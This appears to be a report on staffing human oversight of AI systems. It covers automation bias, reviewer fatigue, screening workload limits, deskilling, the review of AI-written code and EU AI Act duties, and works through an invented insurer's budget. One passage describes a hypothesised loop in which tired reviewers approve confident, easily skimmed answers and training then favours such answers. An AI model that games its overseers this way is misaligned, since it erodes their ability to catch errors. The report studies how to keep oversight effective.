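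Experience helps reviewers resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Wrong suggestions were much more common than they would be in a good system, which could have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual, but most still followed them.

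### What the "brain fry" survey found

These experiments measured performance, whereas a March 2026 survey for Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked workers how AI made them feel. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, reports on the survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had at some time experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches.

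Oversight was the most tiring way to use AI in a survey covered by ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. Workers whose jobs involved a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs involved little. Self-rated productivity rose with a second AI tool, rose less with a third, and fell with a fourth. "Brain fry" was most common in marketing, at 26%, and affected 18% of software developers and about 9% of managers and leaders.

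The survey asked people about one point in time, so it cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue. Employers may give the most oversight to people who already have the hardest jobs. Bedard told Axios that the team had noticed the problem in people whom others saw as high performers, which fits that explanation as well as the one in the headline. Similarly, someone may use four AI tools because her work is chaotic, and the chaos, rather than the tools, may make her less productive.

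The survey relied on people to judge whether "excessive" AI use had caused their fatigue, which is hard to know about oneself, and it asked only whether this had ever happened, not how often. The 19% difference is in ratings of overload, not amounts of information. Nobody checked whether the tired workers missed more errors. The survey gives employers good reason to ask their own reviewers how they are coping, but it doesn't support a rule such as "no more than three tools".

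The researchers advised managers to redesign work to require less human oversight of agents. That makes sense if the organisation also gives its agents less to do or makes their errors less harmful. Otherwise reviewers have less work, but the errors they would have caught remain.

### Limits in other inspection jobs

US federal law limits how many slides a cytology screener, who looks for abnormal cells on Pap tests, may examine in a day. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* dates the limit to the years after newspaper reports in 1987 about "Pap mills". Under 42 CFR 493.1274, one person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours of work. Someone who spends only four hours examining slides may examine at most 50. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each screener based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. Roberson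 (2012), writing on behalf of a professional society, pointed out that 100 is an absolute maximum and not a performance target.

Semi-automated systems made slides harder to count. The computer selects the parts of a slide that a screener should look at, and she examines the whole slide only if she sees something abnormal or the computer fails. Laboratories counted these slides inconsistently, so in 2010 the FDA, which regulates medical devices, published a standard method. Looking only at the selected parts counts as half a slide, a full manual review as one, and doing both as one and a half. The method comes from the FDA and the manufacturers' instructions, which the federal rules require laboratories to follow.

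An insurer could copy the last part of that method. A screener who rejects the machine's shortcut and examines the whole slide gets credit for more work than if she had never used the machine. If Cardiff set a daily limit, rejecting a draft and deciding the case by hand should count as six reviews.

In the presentation *Cytology Workload Issues*, Gutierrez (2016), an FDA official, says that the 100-slide limit rests on expert opinion. The limit allows an average of 4.8 minutes a slide. A government study of 102 screeners found that the median time for a full manual review was close to this, but a limit based on slower screeners' times would be below 100. Gutierrez proposed giving each screener her own weights, updated from her recent speed. A screener could then earn a higher limit by rushing, although he suggested keeping the weights within a fixed range.

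The newest systems use AI to choose the images. *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), Hologic's instructions for one of these systems, counts each AI-assisted review as half a slide, so a screener may do up to 200 a day, at 2.4 minutes each. In Hologic's study, the median review times of 12 screeners ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and faster screeners were about as accurate as slower ones.

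That comparison is between different people, so it cannot show what happens when one person speeds up. A skilled screener may be both fast and accurate, but still miss more if her employer makes her go faster. The study also could not measure how well people find abnormalities when they are rare, because between 31% and 39% of the slides at each site were abnormal, far more than in routine screening. For the same reason, an insurer should be wary of a vendor's test in which a third of the drafts contain errors.

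Other limits for the same job are stricter. CAP Today reports a professional recommendation that screeners average no more than 70 slides a day. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) lists a state limit of 80, which a laboratory director could raise to 96 for an accurate screener who examined only Pap slides. In August 2026, the department proposed raising the limit to 100, the federal maximum. New York also requires laboratories to reassess screeners every three months, instead of every six, during their first year with a semi-automated device. An office that introduces a new AI system could sensibly do the same with its reviewers.

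Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport screeners should normally review X-ray images of cabin baggage for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes away from images. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The Commission amended the regulation in February 2026 and called the changes minor. A 2025 draft amendment did not list viewing time among the areas it would tighten.

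Buser and colleagues write that the 20-minute limit did not come from research on X-ray images and probably came from the older vigilance experiments. They recommend considering 30 or 40 minutes, partly because the shorter limit makes staffing difficult. A laboratory study they cite found no difference in novices' performance between several patterns of breaks. Another found that professional screeners who worked for an hour without a break felt more distress than those who took breaks. Breaks may therefore improve screeners' comfort more than their accuracy, at least over an hour, but comfort still matters to an employer that wants to keep its reviewers.

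The slide limit and the airport viewing limit show that a regulator can set a firm limit before the evidence is precise, though an insurance office cannot copy either number. Both also leave room for judgement, since laboratories adjust the slide limit to the person and the viewing limit stops applying when the flow of images is interrupted.

### A reviewer's working day

Suppose Cardiff's 24 handlers share the review work, and 20 of them are working on a given day. Each has 12 drafts to review, which takes 72 minutes. The manager could schedule this as one block or as three sessions of about 24 minutes, with other work between them. The table shows how much time splitting the reviews and some other measures might take. The times are assumptions, which the office would have to replace with its own.

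| Measure | How Cardiff might do it | Extra hours a week | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sessions and rotation | Three sessions a day instead of one, each extra start costing 3 minutes | 10 | Handlers lose their thread, and the rota is harder to run |
| Inserted test errors | One test draft per handler a week, 15 minutes to prepare and 6 to review | 7 | Tests cover only errors the office has thought of |
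| Own judgement first | 5 extra minutes on each of the 200 complicated claims | 17 | Handlers may dislike it or enter a careless guess |
| Feedback on misses | 10 minutes of staff time for each of the 24 wrong decisions that get through | 4 | It arrives late and can feel like blame |
| Unaided practice | Each handler decides one claim a week without a draft | 8 | Some customers get a decision without the AI's help |

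The 24-minute sessions are a cautious choice, and Cardiff could try longer ones if its handlers prefer them. What handlers do between sessions also matters. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. A phone shift full of angry callers changes the task but gives little rest. NHS Cancer Screening Programmes' *Laboratory Organisation* (2003) advised British cervical screeners to take 20-minute breaks, ideally away from the screening room.

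Test errors measure attention, and they also give reviewers something to find when real errors are rare. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about 2% of the images contained an inserted threat. Airports insert threats partly because real ones are so rare that screeners would otherwise almost never find one. At Cardiff's current error rate, a handler already sees about four wrong drafts a week, so one more makes little difference. If the error rate fell to 0.8%, she would see one about every two and a half weeks, and a weekly test draft would more than triple the share of drafts that contain an error.

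The airport software tells screeners immediately whether an image contained a test, so a miss becomes a lesson. Cardiff could do the same, and its tests should vary enough that handlers cannot recognise them by their style. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring of this kind is workplace surveillance, that employers can reuse the data to judge performance, and that people start working to the measure once it counts against them. A handler who fears for her bonus will look for the tests instead of the errors. Cardiff should therefore tell its handlers that it uses tests, and keep individual scores out of pay decisions. (The combined results can also serve as evidence in an audit.)

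To reduce deference, the software can hide the draft until the handler has recorded her own view. For a storm claim, she might note whether the policy covers the damage and roughly how much the insurer should pay. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this also leaves a record. If she often changes a right answer to match a wrong draft, her manager can see that the problem is deference, which more training in insurance law would not fix.

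Doing this for all 1,200 claims would take 100 hours a week, nearly as long as the reviewing itself, so it makes sense to reserve the practice for complicated claims. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people like such systems less. Another risk is that a handler who has committed to a wrong answer will defend it against a correct draft.

Feedback on real misses comes more slowly than feedback on tests, because an error may surface only when a customer complains. It is still worth returning the file to the reviewer who approved the draft and showing her what she overlooked. Unlike tests, real misses include errors that nobody at the insurer thought to look for.

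The developer may also learn from the handlers' approvals, which creates a less obvious risk. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired people approve confident, easily skimmed answers, the developer treats the approvals as a sign of success, and training makes the system produce more such answers. They do not claim to have observed this loop. An insurer that sends its approvals to a vendor could reduce the risk by sending only decisions that someone has rechecked.

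The measures in the table take about 46 hours a week in total. They would raise the time each handler at work needs for review and related duties from eight hours a week to about ten, before any allowance for busy weeks. An escaped error does harm equivalent to 490 minutes of staff time by the earlier estimate, so the measures are worthwhile if they prevent about 6 of the 24 wrong decisions that get through each week. That would raise the detection rate from 75% to 81%. If the insurer counted only its own rework, the measures would have to prevent 31 wrong decisions a week, which is more than the 24 that get through.

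Nobody has tested this combination, so Cardiff should not assume it will get the 6. It could introduce the measures one at a time, starting with test errors because they show whether the other measures help.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who stays alert can still lose skill and miss an error that she would have recognised five years earlier. The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths that may become cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

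Before the centres introduced AI, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the detection rate of Cardiff's reviewers also fell by about a fifth, about 39 wrong decisions a week would get through instead of 24.

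A serious weakness of the study is that the two periods differed in more than the use of AI. The doctors performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so they may have been busier. They also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is lower than their rate without it a few months earlier. Either the AI didn't help, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI to highlight things, which they might drop after a few weeks without it.

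The study gives reason to worry that doctors' skills fade when they work with AI, but it doesn't establish how fast. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI and others to continue without it, then compare how well both groups perform unaided over a year or more.

Later work offers firmer evidence on the related question of whether people learn less when AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic randomly assigned 52 software developers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is much of what a reviewer does. The developers with AI did not finish significantly faster. Among them, those who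 asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

The experiment covered one short session and tested learning, not the loss of existing skills. Mitchell and colleagues draw a similar distinction between experts whose skills fade and newcomers who never acquire them. The second problem looks worse for an employer because newcomers, unlike experts, have no earlier skill to refresh through practice.

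#### Regular practice without AI

Reviewers can keep their skills from fading by continuing to do the task themselves. At Cardiff, each handler could decide one claim a week from the original file without seeing a draft, which takes 24 minutes longer than reviewing one. The system can still produce a draft, which a colleague compares with the handler's decision before the letter goes out. This comparison protects the customer if the handler is out of practice, and it gives the handler feedback while she still remembers the file.

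The practice claims should resemble the ones where reviewers matter most. A handler who practises only on lost suitcases may not stay good at complicated claims. Those take longer by hand, so the 8 hours a week in the table is probably an underestimate. Nobody knows how much practice is enough, but an office could compare the quality of decisions made without AI from one quarter to the next and add practice if it declines.

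#### Where the next reviewers come from

Practice only helps people the insurer has already hired. New claims handlers traditionally learned on simple claims, which are also the easiest to automate. An insurer that hands these claims to an AI system has less reason to employ beginners, but it still needs people who can judge whether the system's drafts are right.

The shortage takes years to appear. Suppose 17% of Cardiff's 24 handlers leave each year, the average rate in APCO's survey of emergency centres, and a beginner needs two years to become a competent reviewer. Four handlers leave in the first year. To replace them, the office has to hire about six beginners a year, because some will leave during training. If it hires none, it has about 14 handlers after three years. If it starts recruiting then, the first new reviewers are ready two years later, when only 9 of the original handlers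 remain.

Those nine could still cover the 156 hours of review and rework if they did little else, so the office might see no shortage on its rota until a storm came or two of them resigned. It could then hire experienced handlers from other insurers, unless those insurers had also stopped training them. Each insurer saves money by leaving the training to its competitors, so the whole industry can run short of experienced handlers.

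Some evidence suggests that employers are hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. Payroll records cannot prove that AI caused the fall, and economists disagree about how much of it AI explains.

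Cardiff could keep some simple claims for its beginners. With six new hires a year, it would have about 11 people in training at any time. If each decided ten claims a week by hand, that would take about 44 hours more than reviewing drafts of the same claims, or a tenth of the 444 hours that the AI system saves. Cardiff would also have to pay the beginners' salaries and have someone check their work.

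This money may be wasted if AI systems improve so much that the insurer needs far fewer reviewers in five years. But training too many handlers is easier to correct than training too few. The insurer can move extra handlers to other work or stop hiring for a year, while a shortage takes two years to fix because new handlers have to be trained.

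## How software teams review code written by AI

The Cardiff claims office is invented, so its figures can only illustrate how the parts of a staffing plan fit together. Software teams provide real figures because AI already writes much of their code and their tools record who reviewed each change, when, and with what comments.

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to an October securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Google DeepMind reported the same month that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The figures are compatible because Anthropic counted who wrote the code and Google DeepMind counted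 whether a person had to get involved. Neither figure measures how carefully anyone reviewed the code.

Most teams review code through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, with a description of what it does and why. Automated tests run on the change, and one or more colleagues read the changed lines, leave comments and ask for corrections. Once a reviewer approves the change, someone merges it into the main program. If it causes trouble later, the team can often undo it. Review catches defects, but developers also use it to learn how the program works and to teach junior colleagues.

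### What happened when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the fullest records of how AI affects code review. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized customer-support software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and the average active developer opened 44 a month, up from 21.

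The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts these shares into numbers, starting from 100 pull requests.

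| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly as much as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Nearly nine in ten of the additional pull requests got either an approval without comment or no human review, apparently because each reviewer could do only a fairly fixed amount of careful reviewing.

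An approval without comments isn't necessarily rubber-stamping, since the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. But the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61, which should have given reviewers more to comment on.

The obvious signs of poor quality did not increase. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same place. He et al. treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Counting reverts does not capture faults that nobody has noticed, or code that works but that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

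The study's evidence on output is stronger than its evidence on review. The researchers estimated AI's effect on output by comparing how each developer's output changed after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose use had stayed the same. They found that output rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level. For review, they could only track the whole company over time, with no other company for comparison. Part of the fall in human review may therefore have another cause, although a tripling of the work is a fairly good explanation by itself.

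### Who does the extra work

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Of those surveyed, 78% had seen the number of pull requests needing review rise since AI-written ones became common. Many objected that AI reduces the effort of writing a change but not of checking it, so an author who skips the explanation and testing leaves that work to the reviewer. One respondent said such authors treat the reviewer as "a human debugger".

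The researchers also asked how willing people were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed its automated tests. For a cleanup meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, 52% would probably accept a person's version, but only 20% an AI's. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8% and 5%. The survey probably exaggerates the gap, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation. It also records only what reviewers say they would do, so it cannot show whether AI-written changes contain more errors.

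Most respondents did not object to AI authorship itself, and only 13% said they left AI-written pull requests until last. They were much more likely to postpone or skip a pull request if it had a vague, AI-generated description (65%), was very large without a clear breakdown (51%), or changed the program's behaviour without tests (51%). An author can fix all of these problems before review.

Developers at one large multinational software company describe similar pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 of them, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% had found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% had found it easier. 47% said it was now more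 common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said it was less common.

One interviewee complained that leaders assume AI can finish a job in 40 minutes, while the time for reviewing the work is "not factored into anything". Claims handlers at the invented insurer's Leeds office have the same problem because their manager gave them no time for checking.

Only 9% of the developers invited to the survey gave usable answers, and those struggling with review may have been more likely to respond. The comparisons also rely on developers' memory of how review used to be. The survey is good evidence that many developers feel overloaded, but weaker evidence of how much AI contributed.

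### Whether an AI reviewer lightens the load

If AI can write code faster than people can check it, the natural response is to have AI check it too. GitHub, which hosts code for many projects, introduced an AI reviewer called Copilot in February 2025. It reads a pull request, comments on possible bugs and security problems, and suggests improvements, but a person still decides whether to merge the change.

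*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examined maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. It compared 689 maintainers who began using Copilot's reviews with 1,902 who did not, between March 2024 and February 2026. After adopting Copilot's reviews, maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and about 10% more pull requests. Together, these increases imply roughly a quarter more comments overall.

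The method compares the change among adopters with the change among maintainers who had not yet adopted, so a general rise in GitHub activity cannot explain the result. But maintainers chose when to start, and they may have turned to Copilot in an unusually busy month. That could also explain why pull requests from human accounts jumped in the month after adoption and later fell below the comparison group's level. It explains the rise in pull requests from automated accounts less well, because that rise lasted. However, projects that automate their reviews may be automating other jobs at the same time, which could also contribute to the lasting rise.

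Most of those automated accounts followed fixed rules to do routine jobs. Only 13 of the 119 belonged to AI agents, and they produced 1.7% of all pull requests. The researchers also could not see how much AI help people had used. The study is therefore about adding an AI reviewer to a project and provides little evidence about reviewing AI-written code. It also counts comments without measuring the time spent on them, and a short, wrong comment may take longer to deal with than a long, correct one.

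Copilot's reviews were associated with slightly faster decisions on pull requests from human accounts. At any given moment, an open pull request from a human account was about 4% more likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed it. Pull requests from automated accounts were about 21% less likely to be merged if Copilot had reviewed them. Neither figure shows that Copilot caused the difference, because projects do not choose at random which changes it reviews.

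In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of developers had personally used AI for reviewing, and most of those with experience of AI review thought it improved the quality and speed of their work. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to try it. Even when a tool speeds up each review, people can fall further behind if the number of changes grows faster.

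AI reviews also need checking. More than half of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and about as many said the comments were too long or complicated at least that often. An organisation should find out what AI reviews miss before counting them as completed checks.

### Whether people should still review code

Some people in the industry want to remove human review because they see it as the bottleneck that keeps companies from getting the promised productivity gains from AI. Newman and colleagues cite a paper that announces the end of code review, and an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the open-source project Debian require a person to review every pull request, for reasons of security and responsibility.

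Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied supports part of the case for removing human review. Human review was slow there. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company also merged far more changes while humans did a smaller share of the review, and the number of reverts per change did not increase.

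People at the company still reviewed two-thirds of pull requests, so it did not test what happens when nobody reviews any. It may also have exempted the safest changes from human review, in which case its steady revert rate is weak evidence about the risky ones. An AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code, particularly if both use the same model.

Teams that stopped reviewing code would lose the other benefits of review. In Newman's survey, 62% agreed that review now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee was reluctant to hand reviewing to an agent because it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". If nobody on a team understands the program, nobody can take over when the agents get stuck. Bainbridge raised the same concern earlier about operators who only monitor automated systems.

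Requiring a person to approve every step encourages rubber-stamping. Suppose a team has time to review 60 changes a week carefully and its agents produce 100. If a person must approve all 100, either the backlog grows by 40 changes a week or reviewers read everything less carefully. The silent approvals at the company in He's study suggest that people under pressure often do the latter.

People can be accountable for code without reading every line. Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers wanted a person who understood the change, had tested it and would maintain it after release. That person is normally the author, or whoever instructed the agent. Before starting a review, 42% of reviewers looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The researchers also cite a count of AI policies among the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of the 118 projects with a policy, 78%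 allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

The evidence is against requiring human review for every change or for none. A team can reasonably merge some changes without human review if it decides in advance which ones, checks a random sample, and names someone responsible for each. This conclusion could change, since AI reviewers are improving quickly and the data in He's study end in April 2026. A team that suspects its AI reviewer is now better than its human reviewers can test this by planting known faults in a set of changes and comparing how many each finds.

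### Comparing the remedies

Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The table gives a selection.

| Remedy | Used it or saw it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent behind it | 36% | 26% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
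| The team blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| The organisation assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| A tool or process decides which changes need review first | 17% | 8% |

A remedy that few people have tried can't get many votes, so a fairer comparison divides the last column by the one before it. By that rough measure, about seven in ten of those who knew of explained intent chose it, compared with about six in ten for size limits and only about a third for extra people or hours.

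This result counts against the view that review mainly lacks staff time. One explanation is that more hours don't fix poorly prepared changes, so reviewers spend the extra time working out what the author meant. But when the researchers asked developers about their own habits, spending more time on review ranked joint first with being selective about what to examine. Reviewers probably need both more time and better-prepared changes. These findings are opinions about what helped, and nobody measured whether any of the remedies caught more defects.

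In the survey, 60% of developers said they saw oversized pull requests more often than before AI, and 13% said less often. Limits on pull request size are easy to enforce, but splitting one large change into five small ones doesn't reduce the amount of code, and a reviewer may approve all five without seeing how they fit together. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents also wanted to limit how many AI-written pull requests one person can have open at once. Such a limit reduces the load and encourages developers to finish one change before asking an agent for the next.

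Authors can explain and test their code with less effort than reviewers can, because they should already know what it is for. But an AI system can also write the explanation, so a fluent description no longer shows that the author understands the change. Nearly half of the developers in Newman's survey said that authors were now more often unable to explain their changes. Reviewers learn more by questioning the author or asking for evidence that fits the risk. For a database change, Rahman's respondents suggested a trial run and a plan for undoing the change.

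Risk tiers direct people's time to the changes where a mistake would do the most damage. Teams have to sort changes by what they touch rather than by how their authors describe them. Rahman's respondents trusted AI least, relative to people, with changes labelled as harmless tidying, since automated tests may not reveal that the program now behaves differently.

A first review by AI probably works best before a colleague sees the change. If the author runs the AI reviewer and deals with its comments, the colleague receives a cleaner change and has fewer comments to check. Copilot's comments usually appear on the pull request, where they can add to the maintainer's work. This may be one reason the maintainers in Xu and colleagues' study had more to do. The AI reviewer's speed advantage also shrank as changes got larger, so AI review is no substitute for keeping changes small.

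None of these studies tested a rota in which developers take turns reviewing code during hours set aside for it. With a rota, a change does not have to wait for one particular colleague to finish her own work, and managers can see the review hours on a schedule. But the person on duty may not know the part of the program being changed. A team can let that person pass unfamiliar changes, within a stated time, to someone who knows the code.

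### Senior approval at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon appeared to have begun requiring senior sign-off on AI-assisted code after several outages of its shopping site, one of which reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

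Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that internal documents obtained by CNBC show Treadwell acknowledging that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established.

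Amazon tightened reviews of changes to its most important retail systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary rules for about 335 systems, with additional approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two reviews before a change could go live. After a separate interruption at its cloud business, Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

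It is unclear whether Amazon gave anyone time for the additional reviewing. Canadian Occupational Safety reports what engineers had to obtain and write down, but mentions no hours set aside for the colleagues who had to approve their work. Amazon had laid off about 14,000 corporate workers the previous October and another 16,000 in January. The layoffs are a reason to ask whether reviewers were overloaded, though they do not show that they were.

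The disputed rule, which requires senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change, could take up most of their available time. Suppose a team of ten has two senior engineers, and the other eight each open ten AI-assisted changes a week. At 30 minutes a change, the approvals take 40 hours, or 20 hours for each senior engineer. If each has 25 hours available, like a Cardiff reviewer, that leaves five hours for all other work. If their manager expects them to keep up their other work and they can spare only three or four hours for approvals, they have about five minutes for each change. Senior approval is practical for the riskiest changes, where experience matters most, but requiring it for every change would probably tire senior engineers or lead them to approve changes too quickly.

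### A week's review budget for a team of ten

The same team can estimate how much time more selective review would take. At the rate He and colleagues recorded in April 2026, ten developers open about 100 pull requests a week. Suppose 40 are low-risk (such as documentation and small changes to internal tools), 50 are ordinary features and bug fixes, and 10 affect payments, log-in or customer data. The review times below are assumptions, which a team should replace with its own measurements.

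| Work | Quantity | Time | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk changes | Random sample of 10 from 40 | 10 minutes each | 1.7 |
| Ordinary changes | 50, with one reviewer | 40 minutes each | 33.3 |
| High-risk changes | 10, with two reviewers, one of them senior | 75 minutes per reviewer | 25 |
| Second look after corrections | 30 | 10 minutes each | 5 |
| Undoing and repairing bad changes | 3 | 2 hours each | 6 |
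| Updating the AI reviewer's instructions | | | 2 |
| Total | | | 73 |

An AI system reviews all 100 changes before any colleague sees them. If people gave each of the 40 low-risk changes the same 40 minutes as an ordinary one, they would need nearly 27 hours. Reviewing only a sample of them saves 25 hours, the same amount of time the team uses to read its ten riskiest changes twice.

The team has to set aside about 91 hours a week (73 / 0.8) to run at 80% utilisation, so that a busy day does not create a lasting queue. That is about 9 hours per person, within the range that the median developer in Newman's survey already reported. Because of leave and sickness, only about 8.4 of the ten people are at work on an average day, so each person at work needs closer to 11 hours a week.

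On a rota, this comes to about nine two-hour shifts a day. Everyone at work does roughly one, with no meetings or coding during it. Two or three people are on duty at any time. The senior engineers spend a combined 12.5 hours a week on their share of the high-risk changes, less than a third of the 40 hours they would need to approve everything.

Review time also includes authors' own checks. If authors spend 12 minutes on each change running the AI reviewer, dealing with its comments and writing down what the change is for, that adds 20 hours. All review then takes 111 of the team's 250 available hours, or 44%. Checking is a larger part of the job because AI now does most of the writing.

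If the team reviews a sample of ten low-risk changes a week, it needs about seven months to collect the 299 error-free changes that would let it say with confidence that fewer than 1% are faulty. It should therefore start by reviewing all 40 low-risk changes each week, which adds 5 hours of work at 10 minutes per change, and review fewer once the results justify it.

The budget also limits how much code the team can accept. Another 20 ordinary changes a week would need about 15 more hours of review and raise utilisation from 80% to 96%, where queues grow quickly. Since AI agents can produce those 20 changes with very little effort, the team should agree on a limit before it reaches that point. For example, it could agree that nobody starts an agent on a new change while more than 20 changes, about a day's work, are waiting for a reviewer.

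## Checking whether oversight is resourced in practice

The software team's plan includes 73 hours of review, but somebody has to check whether people actually work them. A manager can cancel review shifts before a deadline, and developers can approve changes in seconds, while the plan stays the same. An auditor can detect this by comparing the plan with the records. European and British law both give organisations a reason to check, although neither sets the number of hours.

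### What EU law asks of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text of the EU AI Act's duties for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. A deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

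Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, for example with a stop button. The provider must also indicate which oversight measures the deployer should take. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people with the knowledge and authority to carry out those measures. A company cannot avoid these duties by arguing that a person makes the final decision, because the law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk.

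The duties do not apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them a few days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to technical standards and national authorities' preparations running late. The same law softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to support their staff in developing that knowledge.

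Mayer Brown notes that a system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though it is unclear how this applies to public authorities. An employer could therefore use an old hiring tool for years without ever coming under the duty to staff its oversight.

The Act would probably not cover the invented insurer's household claims, because both offices are in Britain and the insurance uses on the high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. The wording of Article 26 is still a useful standard for an auditor, provided that someone can define "support".

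### Whether "support" includes time

Article 26 does not define support or mention working time, but time is arguably part of the "necessary" support it requires. A reviewer with 200 files and one free hour has 18 seconds for each, which is too little to oversee the system however much training or authority she has. The article also lists support separately from competence, training and authority, so support must add something to them, and workable conditions are an obvious candidate. Article 14 also supports this reading, since it calls for effective oversight.

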